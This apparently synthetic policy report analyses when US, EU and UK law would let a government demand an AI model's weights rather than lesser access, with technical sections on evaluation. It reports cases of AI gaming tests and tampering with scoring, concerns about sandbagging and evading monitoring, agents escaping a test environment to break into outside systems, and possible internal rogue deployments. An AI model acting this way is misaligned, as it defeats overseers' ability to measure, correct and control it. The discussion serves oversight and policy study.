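# When may a government demand an AI model's weights if lesser access might do? Necessity and proportionality tests in US, EU and UK law

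## What does a demand for model weights involve, and what do the legal tests ask?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model acquires in training. A language model turns text into numbers, combines those numbers with its weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and turns the result back into text. A model's abilities come mostly from its weights, which are easy to copy. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy, the accompanying code and enough computer chips can run the model without the developer's knowledge. They can also alter it, for instance by training away its refusal to discuss nerve agents.

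Governments now test the most capable models for dangerous abilities before release, and officials must decide whether to question the model, look inside it or take a copy. Courts in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have long heard cases in which officials demanded more from a private party than their purpose seemed to need, and a developer who objected to handing over its weights would rely on the doctrines from those cases. No known ruling concerns a demand for weights, so courts would have to apply the doctrines by analogy with disputes over things such as donor lists and business records.

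### The four levels of access

The shallowest level is access through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send inputs to a model and receive its outputs while the developer keeps and runs the model. Engineers also call this black-box access because the tester sees only the inputs and outputs. If the model declines to explain how to culture a pathogen, for example, the tester cannot easily tell whether the model lacks the information, was trained to decline, or produced an answer that a separate filter blocked.

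Deeper API access, or grey-box access, gives the tester more to work with while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer may switch off the filters, supply a version with less training to refuse, or show the reasoning text that the model writes before it answers. It may also open a fine-tuning interface, through which the tester trains the model further on chosen examples. Access of this kind already exists. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Under these agreements, government evaluators receive versions with reduced safeguards and may test them inside classified environments, if JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* is right.

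With supervised weight access, the tester works directly on the weights, on premises or hardware that the developer controls, and leaves without a copy. Depending on the terms, the tester can record the intermediate values inside the network, change some of the weights and observe the effect, or retrain the model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose something close to this for private auditors. They would give auditors access to model internals in proportion to the scope of the audit, and would show certain sensitive information only to part of the audit team, on site and under a restrictive nondisclosure agreement. They concede that an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest of their four levels of assurance, and they do not think the top two levels are feasible yet. A government lawyer would cite this concession,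 but the levels describe audits of whole companies, so it applies only partly to a test of one model.

In a weight transfer, the developer gives the government a copy of the model's weights, which the government keeps and runs on its own systems. In practice, an order would also have to cover the code that runs the weights and some documentation. Even then, the government would have to make sure that the copy is of the model the developer intends to release.

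### Seeing the model and holding the copy

These levels of access differ in two ways that people often confuse, so they do not form a single scale. One is visibility, meaning how much of the model the tester can see and manipulate. The other is custody, meaning who holds the copy.

Moving from plain API access to supervised weight access gives officials much more visibility into the model, while the developer keeps custody. Transferring the weights then gives the government control of the machine they run on but adds no visibility, because a tester at the developer's site could in principle run the same experiments. A government can also have custody without visibility. For example, a developer could install a sealed copy in a government facility and let officials only send it questions.

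The distinction matters because much of the argument for "access to the weights" is an argument for looking inside the model. If an official's concern is that outputs alone cannot reveal a hidden ability, supervised access addresses it. To justify a transfer, the official needs reasons for the government to hold its own copy, and there are some good ones. A list of classified questions about biological weapons reveals what the government knows and fears, and a developer that hosts the test may be able to read the list. A developer that controls the hardware also controls the timetable, and might in theory tamper with the test. Officials with their own copy can test it again if a new technique appears six months later. Yet several of these concerns could be partly addressed without a copy, such as by banning the developer from logging the government's queries or giving officials a right to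 return.

### The example demand

This report uses one hypothetical order to compare the three legal systems. A government office orders an AI developer to deliver a copy of an unreleased model's weights. The office plans to run the copy on its own systems to find out how much the model would help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The developer accepts that the government may test for this, but instead of a copy it offers 30 days of API access with the safeguards off, followed by supervised access to the weights at its own site. The office rejects the offer and insists on the copy.

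The first part of the offer is deeper API access with the safeguards off, and the second is access to the weights themselves. Together they would give the office most of the visibility it could want but no custody of the weights, so the dispute is about custody. A court that compared the demand for a copy of the weights with API access alone would be deciding an easier case than the one before it.

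The offer is plausible, because thirty days is also the maximum period of government access in the voluntary scheme that President Trump ordered in June 2026 (Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The order to hand over a copy is more speculative. The comparison assumes that some law in each system gives the office power to make such an order. Without that power, the order fails before any question of proportionality arises.

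### How courts test such a demand

American law has several tests rather than a single proportionality test, and the outcome depends heavily on which one applies. When a measure burdens speech, the court chooses a level of scrutiny. Under strict scrutiny, the government needs a compelling interest and must use the least restrictive means of serving it. Exacting scrutiny, which the Supreme Court has applied to forced disclosure of a charity's donors, requires narrow tailoring (a close fit between the measure and its aim) but not the least restrictive means. Under intermediate scrutiny, which is looser still, the measure must not burden substantially more speech than its aim requires. More lenient tests require little more than a reasonable connection between the measure and its aim. Whether an order to hand over weights burdens speech at all is open to argument.

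In the US, a court can strike down an entire law for facial overbreadth if its unlawful applications are substantial relative to its lawful ones. A single subpoena or order is overbroad in a different sense if it demands more than its purpose justifies, and a judge can fix it by narrowing it. The example demand raises this second problem most directly, and the constitutional rules on searches and subpoenas apply to it whether or not weights count as speech. Some statutes also impose a duty to consider milder measures.

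Under Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, a limit on a right must have a basis in law and be proportionate. For a demand for model weights, the right at stake would most plausibly be the freedom to conduct a business or the right to property. The court asks whether the measure pursues a legitimate aim, whether it is suitable for achieving that aim, and whether it is necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would achieve the aim. Finally, it weighs what the public gains against what the right-holder loses. UK courts follow nearly the same steps when a claimant relies on the Human Rights Act 1998, but in an ordinary challenge to an official decision they usually apply the rationality standard, which is easier for the government to meet.

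In the example demand, the office should pass the first steps easily, since few aims are weightier than preventing a biological attack and a copy of the weights plainly helps with the testing. Necessity is harder to show. That step most resembles narrow tailoring, so the American and European arguments would overlap there more than their vocabulary suggests. Even if a European or British court agreed that nothing short of a copy would do, it could still find against the office at the balancing stage. The American speech tests have no separate balancing step at the end.

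When a court considers a less intrusive alternative, it has to compare how far each measure intrudes on the developer and how well each serves the government's purpose. An alternative defeats the demand only if it intrudes less and also works well enough. Plain API access intrudes far less than a transfer of the weights, but it does not defeat the demand if the government cannot use it to answer its question.

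The legal tests differ on how well a less intrusive alternative must work. EU courts often ask whether it would be equally effective. British judges ask whether it would unacceptably compromise the objective, which leaves room for some loss. Under intermediate scrutiny, a US agency may reject a milder option if its own choice is not substantially broader than necessary. If the access a developer offers would uncover nine of every ten dangerous abilities that a copy of the weights would uncover, the offer is not equally effective. Whether it unacceptably compromises the objective depends on what the tenth ability is likely to be.

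The outcome also depends heavily on how the office describes its aim. If the aim is to find out whether this model would help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, the developer's offer is a serious alternative to a copy. If the aim is to keep the model for study after some future incident, only a copy will do, and the necessity test no longer limits the demand much. A careful judge would look for the aim in the legal power behind the order and distrust one that the office framed afterwards. Secrecy makes the judge's task harder, because a developer can hardly show that its offer is enough for a test whose contents it may not see. Under the American scheme, the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the classified threshold for dangerous cyber ability and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises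 this arrangement for lacking outside validation.

Lesser access could disrupt a developer more than handing over the weights. A transfer takes the developer almost no time, while a month of API access and a visit by government scientists could delay a release and occupy its staff. The office might therefore argue that its demand is the less intrusive one. The developer would probably reply that the delay is temporary but the government would keep the copy. That reply is weaker if the office promises to delete the copy on a fixed date. A time-limited copy is also a less intrusive version of the demand, and a court may consider it even if neither party proposes it.

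### Government testing in late 2026

Of the three jurisdictions, only the EU has a binding power that names weights. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) includes them among the kinds of access that the European Commission may require, but does not settle who keeps a copy. US federal testing rests on Executive Order 14409, which leaves the form of access open and disclaims any mandatory licence. Officials finished the voluntary framework by August, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, but it was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026)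 come from different political camps, but both regard the US system as licensing in practice. They point to the loss of public access to Anthropic's Fable model in June, after the Commerce Department imposed export controls, and to OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Both episodes concerned release, so they are evidence of pressure on developers but not of a power to take weights. UK testing rests on agreement. The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, cannot compel companies to share models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of such a power among ten gaps. The institute still gets access by negotiation. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament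 in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that it was evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon after talks with the laboratories and the US government to retain early access. The law may change. In October ministers tabled a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads as a broad power to inspect AI companies and require tests. In early December, however, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models and warned that acting alone could cost Britain access to technology from abroad, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

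## What can each level of access show, and what does it expose?

In the example demand, the developer offers almost everything except custody of the weights. A court comparing the offer with the demand would need to know what the office could learn from its own copy but not at the developer's site, and what harm the copy might cause. Both answers depend on the purpose of the test. An office looking for a single dangerous answer needs far less access than one seeking assurance that the model cannot give one.

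### How researchers grade access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside testing into three levels by how deeply testers can access the model, what the developer tells them and how long they have. At Access Level 1 (AL1), testers question the model before release. They can use a version without refusal training, read its raw reasoning and switch off its filters. At AL2, they can also fine-tune the model on their own data and see log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each word. This lets them spot a dangerous answer that the model rarely gives but came close to giving. At AL3, testers can read and change the activations (the intermediate values inside the network) and retrain the model towards a goal they design.

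AL1 and AL2 allow at least 20 business days, and AL3 allows more. The developer offers 30 days, or about 21 business days, which only just meets the minimum for AL1 and AL2. That is still longer than outside testers had with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was a week at most.

Researchers do not agree on what to call each level of access. Charnock and colleagues call AL1 "black-box" access, although it includes much of what counts here as deeper API access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for the position of a business customer who can read logs and system prompts but cannot see the model's internals. An order for "grey-box access" would therefore be ambiguous, and its drafter would do better to list the operations that testers may perform.

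None of the three levels requires the government to hold a copy of the weights. Even at AL3, according to Charnock and colleagues, the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let testers work through an API or on site. This supports the developer in the example, but the office can reasonably point out that, as of January 2026, no outside tester had piloted AL3 access on a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private). The evidence for examining a model's internals comes from models with public weights, which researchers can download and study for as long as they like.

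### Finding a dangerous ability

Plain API access can be enough to prove that a model has a dangerous ability. If a tester gets the model to give correct instructions for making a pathogen more transmissible, the model has that ability, and inspecting its weights later could not disprove it. Switching off the safeguards speeds up the search because the tester no longer has to work around refusals.

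However, a successful test result shows a capability only if the model did not cheat. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, ran into this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had API access to the finished model, to a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails, and to the raw reasoning. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. But the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and discarding them gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Access to the weights would not have fixed the tasks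 that the model exploited.

### Ruling an ability out

Failed attempts prove much less than successful ones. Suppose a tester asks a model for a working exploit 300 times and it fails every time. If the attempts are independent, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 1%. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would still fail all 300 attempts in about one test out of twenty. An attacker who could make 1,000 attempts against a model with that 1% success rate would almost certainly get a working exploit.

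More queries reduce this statistical uncertainty, but they do not help if the tester is asking in the wrong way. A better prompt, better software around the model or some extra training might raise the success rate from nearly zero to 50%. METR had this problem in September 2024, when it tested OpenAI's o1-preview. O1-preview did no better than the best public model METR had tested, but METR could not confidently put an upper limit on o1-preview's abilities.

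Brundage and colleagues urge the same caution about their lowest audit level. An auditor with a few weeks of API access might report finding "no evidence" that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks, but such an audit cannot detect abilities that take sophisticated techniques to draw out. The example demand concerns almost exactly this question about cyberattacks, so a court should not treat an API test that finds no evidence as a full answer.

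Deeper access reduces the doubt by giving testers advantages that an ordinary attacker lacks. If a model without refusal training still cannot help after specialists have fine-tuned it on relevant material, a less skilled user will probably fail too. Access to the model's internals can reveal more. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which altering them exposed abilities that questioning had missed entirely. But no level of access, not even having a copy of the model, can prove that an ability is absent. A right to return to the developer's site when better techniques appear would help only if the developer had to preserve the model.

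### Testing the safeguards

Officials testing whether safeguards work need access to the system the public will use, because much of a developer's protection lies outside the weights, in filters on inputs and outputs, account checks and monitoring. A tester needs to attack that system as a user would, then switch off one layer at a time to see which stopped the attack. Deeper API access is enough for this. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have already given the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, several versions of their filters, along with filter scores and documented weaknesses.

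A copy of the weights is worse than an API for testing safeguards. The copy would not include the filters unless the order covered them too, and the office would have to rebuild the developer's system before it could test it. An office that relied on safeguard testing to justify a transfer would have trouble showing that the transfer was suitable, let alone necessary.

### Detecting sandbagging

Sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability when tested, is the strongest technical reason for examining more than a model's outputs. OpenAI's system card for o3 summarises METR's 15-day test of earlier versions of the model, and METR's *Evaluation reports* dates the test to April 2025. In one task, which involved speeding up a piece of code, the model tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. That raised the question of whether it might also hide its abilities. METR saw no sign of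 deliberate sandbagging in the outputs but warned that it would not necessarily show there. METR thought reliable detection would probably require analysing the model's internal reasoning.

In later evaluations, METR got some of the access it had lacked. By November 2025, when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it could read reasoning traces and had written assurances from OpenAI, including one that training had not directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR found no evidence of sandbagging, but it called its evidence weak and had not verified the assurances. In June 2026 it read GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning and saw the model reasoning about the test environment. METR found the model's misbehaviour reassuring, because a model that cheats openly has probably not learned to hide it. A better-behaved successor might worry METR more, because it could have learned to evade monitoring.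 METR said that ruling this out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. That seems to mean the systems used for training and monitoring, which a copy of the weights would not contain.

Access to a model's internals can help an auditor, but one study suggests that each step deeper does not bring a proportionate gain. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. One set of probes had to tell lies from honest replies by four language models with public weights. These probes did better when they could read a hidden layer as well as the text of the reply, but further layers added little. More access did not always help the probes detect kinds of lie they had not seen in training, but making the probes larger did. The study concerns lies in general, not hidden abilities,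 and better probes might get more out of the same access.

Goyal and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that supports the office's case. Teams competed to find a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. A team with the weights and the training data found it, and a team limited to API access did not. But the example demand does not cover training data.

Supervised weight access is therefore the lowest level that allows a serious search for sandbagging. Fine-tuning through an API is a partial substitute, because training a model on correct answers may reveal an ability that sandbagging had hidden. Nobody has yet shown that either method works reliably on the most capable closed models.

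### Checking what fine-tuning could unlock

An official may want to know what the model would do if someone retrained it. If the concern is customers using the developer's fine-tuning service, deeper API access closely reproduces the threat, provided that the developer turns off its checks on the training data. If the concern is theft, the tester should be able to do whatever a thief could, including retraining the model in ways that no commercial service offers. The tester would then need supervised weight access or an unusually open API.

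To find out whether retraining makes the model better at designing pathogens, the tester has to supply material about pathogens, and the developer may be able to read it. Classified questions raise the same problem, but it is more serious here because a good training set could itself be hazardous.

### Confirming that the tested model is the released one

A test provides little evidence about public safety if the developer releases a different model. METR tested earlier versions of o3, and Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change substantially during 20 business days of testing.

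Inspectors with supervised access can calculate a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single weight. After release, they can return and compare it with the hash of the file on the developer's servers. Between visits, testers can check for statistical differences between the released model's answers and log-probabilities and those of the inspected model. Brundage and colleagues list this among the methods for the second of their four audit levels. Even if the weights match, the model may behave differently, because the developer can still change its filters, standing instructions or tools.

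A transferred copy of the weights gives the government a reference for comparison, but it does not show what the developer's servers are running. The government would still need to inspect those servers or test the public service.

All remote testing depends on the developer passing on the model's answers honestly. In another experiment, Goyal and colleagues used probes to judge whether a developer had reported a model's real response or swapped in its response to a different input. Access to the model's internals was decisive, and more queries could not make up for lacking it. The models were small classifiers, far simpler than a language model, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The experiment supports letting government testers control the test, which they can do at the developer's site if the terms are good enough.

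### Deeper access in practice

In the broadest recent exercise, in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and much non-public information about how staff used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concludes that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made them hard to shut down. No test of a public product could have supported that finding, because it concerned internal models and controls. METR reached it from the models' behaviour and the companies' information, without taking any weights away.

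The terms let each company withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, and redact what it had shared. METR also held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor central. A binding order would stop companies from withdrawing or redacting, and it could do so without a transfer of the weights, because the government can compel a company to cooperate with a test on the company's own machines.

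On-site access can also be limited. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, according to Goyal and colleagues. If the developer in the example offered supervised access on those terms, the office could reasonably reject it. A court would therefore have to examine the terms of the offer as closely as the terms of the order.

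### What a transfer puts at risk

Making a second copy of a model's weights gives thieves another place to steal them from. In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American research institute, counted 38 distinct ways to attack the security of model weights. More recently, Brundage and colleagues noted that thieves had taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies, and they suspect that many more thefts remain undisclosed. AI agents have also carried out attacks. Besides the Hugging Face breach, Goyal and colleagues mention that OpenAI's agents broke into Australian government websites. Public websites are much easier to break into than classified networks, so those break-ins are weak evidence about the danger to weights held securely by an intelligence agency.

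The developer's own copy could also be stolen, so the relevant risk is the one the transfer adds. If, for illustration, the developer and the government each have a 3% chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, and the two risks are independent, the transfer raises the chance of at least one theft from 3% to just under 6%. If the developer's risk is 10% and the government's is 1%, the transfer raises it from 10% to only about 11%. Officials with excellent security could therefore answer the objection about theft, but they would have to describe that security to the court.

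Some developers already give customers copies of their weights. Brundage and colleagues list custom weights sent to a data centre that a customer controls among the things an auditor might overlook. A developer that sends out weights for money could hardly argue that any second copy is unacceptable. It could still argue that its contract limits what the customer may do with the weights and that the order sets no such limits on the government.

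Theft of a model's weights is also harder to contain than abuse of an API, because a developer can cut off a tester who misuses the API but cannot recall stolen weights.

A developer that hands over its weights also loses control over how the model is used, even if nobody steals anything. The office wants to measure the model's skill at cyberattacks, and other parts of the state might like to use that skill. The NSA, which helps run the American testing scheme, also gathers intelligence from foreign computer networks. In August one of its senior officials said that it wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Access need not mean weights, and the remark does not show that the agency plans to use test copies for operations. But once a developer transfers the weights, it can no longer see how much the model is being used and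 has to rely on the government's promise about how it will use it.

Access well short of a weight transfer can expose trade secrets. Outsiders have used ordinary API access to recover training data and to train imitations on a model's answers, and Charnock and colleagues write that log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. Supervised access exposes more, though escorts, logs and confidentiality agreements limit what a visitor can take away. Transferring the weights exposes the whole design, along with the code needed to run the model, and a competitor who obtained both would save the cost of training.

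Developers also worry about setting a precedent. A company that gives one government a copy of its weights will find it harder to refuse the next, and each new copy adds to the risk of theft. This argument is better suited to a legislature than to a court, which would probably give it little importance on its own because it depends on what other states choose to do.

Lesser access also has costs. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit at their lowest level, which examines one AI system, costs $300,000 to $600,000, and that an audit at the next level, which also covers the company's wider practices, costs $1 million or more. Deeper audits cost more partly because they take up more of the company's capacity. This supports the office's point that hosting inspectors can burden a developer more than copying a file would.

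### Options short of a full transfer

Secure hardware comes closest to satisfying both sides. The developer loads encrypted weights into a protected area of a chip, called an enclave, and the government loads encrypted questions. In principle, the government learns the results without seeing the weights, and the developer never sees the questions. The chip also issues a signed statement of which program it is running, but both sides have to trust the chip's maker. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have tried this on Nvidia's H100 chips, but only with small systems that no customer uses. Charnock and colleagues say that such tools must become more efficient on large computations, and that all parties still have to be online at the same time. An enclave also suits tests that both sides have agreed in advance better than open-ended research, in which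 researchers use one result to choose the next experiment.

Developer-run experiments expose the least. The government designs a test, the developer's engineers run it on the weights, and officials receive the results. But the developer sees every test and could report selectively, so the method fails when the government has secrets to protect or doubts the developer's honesty. Having officials watch the run would make selective reporting harder, but the developer would still see the test.

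Joint testing lets two governments share one round of access. In 2024 US AISI and UK AISI, as the American and British institutes were then known, jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release, each using its own methods for at least part of the work. This spares the developer a second round of negotiations and could spare it from providing a second copy of the model. But it gives neither government deeper access to the model, and each must either show its classified questions to the other or leave them out. American policy may also prevent joint testing. Conner points out that it is unclear whether the unpublished US framework bars developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

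The table matches each purpose with the lowest level of access that would serve it. The last two rows cover the office's best reasons for wanting custody.

| Purpose | Lowest sufficient level | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a dangerous ability | API access; deeper API access if safeguards block the search | Testers must check that a success is genuine |
| Ruling an ability out | None gives certainty; supervised weight access gives the best evidence | A later technique may reveal what testers missed |
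| Testing safeguards | Deeper API access | The developer may change its filters after the test |
| Detecting sandbagging | Supervised weight access | Nobody has shown that detection is reliable on the most capable closed models |
| Checking what fine-tuning could unlock | Deeper API access for customers' misuse; supervised weight access for theft | The developer may see hazardous training material |
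| Confirming that the tested model is the released one | Supervised weight access, with a second check after release | Filters, instructions and tools can change while the weights stay the same |
| Keeping test questions secret from the developer | Weight transfer or a sealed copy in a government facility, until secure hardware works at full scale | A second copy adds a target for theft |
| Testing again after an incident | Supervised weight access, if the developer must preserve the model and readmit testers | The government depends on the developer to comply |

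## Would the First Amendment require a narrower demand?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech. The Supreme Court has long applied it to forced speech and forced disclosure as well as to censorship. To defeat the example demand on this ground, a developer would have to show first that an order to hand over weights burdens speech, and second that the burden calls for a level of scrutiny under which its offer of lesser access is relevant. The developer is most likely to lose on the first point.

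### Are model weights speech?

The developer would begin with the encryption cases of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project, and the State Department treated it as a munition that needed an export licence. A federal district court and then a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, sided with him because cryptographers use source code, the text that programmers write and read, to explain their ideas to one another. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but added that courts should consider what the code can do when they assess the government's interest in regulating it. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit accepted that code can be both expressive and functional, but upheld an order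 against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind AI models but not the weights. Engineers write those algorithms in readable languages such as Python, and students learn similar techniques in graduate courses, but nobody discusses trillions of weights one at a time. Because weights instruct a machine and not a person, Mark and Scher compare them to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which on their reading of *Bernstein* the Ninth Circuit declined to protect. The court may only have left that question open, however, which would weaken the comparison. Mark and Scher also acknowledge that *Bernstein* does not bind later courts.

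The comparison with object code could help either side. Weights are further from speech than object code, which starts as text that a person wrote, because weights come from training and even specialists mostly cannot read them. But a language model exists to produce language, and critics of regulation would say that nobody can separate its functional parts from the parts that generate expression. A developer could add that it makes editorial choices when it trains a model to refuse some requests and to answer others in a certain tone, and that the weights record those choices. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about what to show in its main feed as expressive. Justice Barrett wrote separately and doubted that the same would be true if the company left those choices to an AI.

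Even if the court accepts all this, the developer must still explain how the order burdens its speech. Bernstein could not publish his program without a licence, whereas the example demand leaves the developer free to publish what it likes and train its model as it likes. The developer also does not have to tell the public anything, because the file goes only to officials, who will run it. The order is more like a demand for a sample of a new drug than a demand for a statement.

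The developer could answer this difficulty by citing cases about donor lists. A list of names is hardly an expressive work either, but courts protect it because disclosure deters people from giving and joining. The developer could argue that government custody has a similar effect on what developers build. If officials held a copy of every model and could search it for political slant, a company might train its next model to please them. But the developer would need evidence of this effect, and the office in the example wants the copy only to test for biological weapons and cyberattacks.

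A developer might also argue that the order falls mainly on companies whose business is expression. TikTok made a related argument against a 2024 law that required the app to separate from its Chinese owner or stop operating in the United States. The Supreme Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* in January 2025. The justices thought it "not clear" that the law directly regulated expression, according to the Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland*, but they recognised that an effective ban burdened the app's users. The developer in the example faces no ban and can release its model on schedule, or nearly so, after copying a file.

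A milder demand can involve more speech than a demand for the weights. If an agency asked the developer to assess the model's dangers in writing, the developer would have to express opinions. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes how the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children. The court applied strict scrutiny because the law required companies to give opinions on harmful content. An agency that ordered risk reports instead of weights might therefore intrude less on the developer's property but face a harder First Amendment test.

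If the transfer does not burden speech, the First Amendment does not limit the order. The order would need only a rational connection to its aim, and a court applying that standard would not ask whether 30 days of API access and a visit to the developer's site would have worked as well. The developer would have to rely on the rules about searches and subpoenas, or on any statute that requires the office to consider milder measures.

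A judge might prefer to avoid deciding whether the First Amendment applies, as the Supreme Court did in *TikTok*, by assuming that it does and upholding the order anyway. But a judge who wants to strike down the order on First Amendment grounds has to hold that the transfer burdens protected expression, and would be the first known to do so.

### How the levels of scrutiny treat alternatives

If the order burdens speech, the level of scrutiny depends on the kind of speech and on why the government is regulating it.

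| Level of scrutiny | When a court applies it | How much a milder alternative matters |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | The measure depends on what a speaker says, or dictates it | Decisive: the government must use the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest |
| Exacting | The government compels disclosure of people's associations | A great deal: the measure must be narrowly tailored, but need not be the least restrictive |
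| Intermediate, for content-neutral measures | The government's reason has nothing to do with the content of speech | Somewhat: the measure must not be substantially broader than necessary |
| Intermediate, for commercial speech (the *Central Hudson* test) | The speech relates to a commercial transaction | Somewhat: the measure must not be more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review | A business must state facts about its products or services that are not controversial | Little: the disclosure must be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

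The developer would ask for strict scrutiny, arguing that the office is interested in its model because of what the model might output. The office would reply that it tests abilities and does not care what opinions the output contains. That reply is more convincing for cyberattacks, which an AI agent can carry out itself, than for biological weapons, where much of the danger lies in what a reader learns. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a ban on teaching specialised skills to terrorist groups regulated speech based on its content. The Court still upheld the ban, deferring heavily to the government on national security. Unlike that ban, the example demand does not forbid any speech, so a court would probably apply a less strict test.

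The example demand would probably fail strict scrutiny. The office would need evidence that it could not answer its question through supervised access at the developer's site. Even if it had that evidence, perhaps because its test questions are classified, the court would then consider less restrictive forms of custody, such as a sealed copy in a government facility or a copy that the office must delete after 90 days. An order with no end date is hard to defend as the least restrictive way to test a model before release.

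### *Bonta* and the donor lists

The Supreme Court set the current form of exacting scrutiny in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California required charities that raised money in the state to give its attorney general a copy of a federal tax schedule with the names and addresses of their major donors, in most cases those who had given more than $5,000 in a year. About 60,000 charities renewed their registrations each year, and nearly all of them had to file the schedule. Two conservative organisations refused because they feared reprisals against their donors, and at trial they produced evidence of bomb threats, stalking and violence.

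California said that it needed charities' donor lists to detect fraud, and the justices accepted that fighting fraud was important. But the trial judge did not find "a single, concrete instance" in which collecting a donor list before an investigation had helped the attorney general. Investigators could get a charity's list with a subpoena or an audit letter when they wanted it. The state objected that a targeted request might tip off a dishonest charity, but its investigators routinely began by sending letters asking for a wide range of information. The attorney general's office had not considered alternatives to collecting every list in advance.

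The Supreme Court struck down the requirement by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the state had to show that it needed to collect every list, given any less intrusive alternatives. He concluded that California's real interest was administrative ease, and that the convenience of having every charity's information "close at hand, just in case" could not justify the burden on donors.

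An official who wants a copy of the weights in case of a future incident is making nearly the same argument. The state's carelessness with confidential documents could also help the developer's case. One of the organisations found almost 2,000 confidential schedules on the attorney general's public website, and its expert could open hundreds of thousands of confidential documents by changing a digit in a web address. The Court held that a promise of confidentiality reduces the burden of disclosure but does not eliminate it, so an office with a poor security record would have trouble dismissing the developer's fear of theft.

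In other respects *Bonta* helps the office. California lost because it demanded disclosure from every charity when it could have asked only the few it suspected. The example demand is already limited to one developer and one model. *Bonta* would be a much better precedent against a law that required every developer above a certain size to deposit its weights with the government. Officials would hold dozens of models, most of which they might never examine, and a court could ask how often they had learned something from a deposited copy that they would have missed on a visit to the developer's site.

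It is also uncertain whether exacting scrutiny applies to disclosures that do not reveal people's associations. Only three justices said that it governs every First Amendment challenge to compelled disclosure, and even they were writing about the disclosure of associations. Justice Thomas would have applied strict scrutiny, while Justices Alito and Gorsuch saw no need to choose, because California lost under either test. All six agreed that exacting scrutiny includes narrow tailoring. The three dissenters, led by Justice Sotomayor, would have required the organisations to prove an actual burden on their donors before they could ask for close tailoring. They warned that companies could now escape reporting duties by "vaguely waving" at privacy concerns. The same objection would apply to a developer with no evidence that transferring its weights would alter anyone's speech.

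If a court applied exacting scrutiny to the example demand, the result would depend on how the office had handled the offer. If the office had rejected it unread, it would be in California's position. It would have a reasonable chance of winning if it could explain in writing which tests it cannot run at the developer's site, because it need not show that a copy is the least restrictive means.

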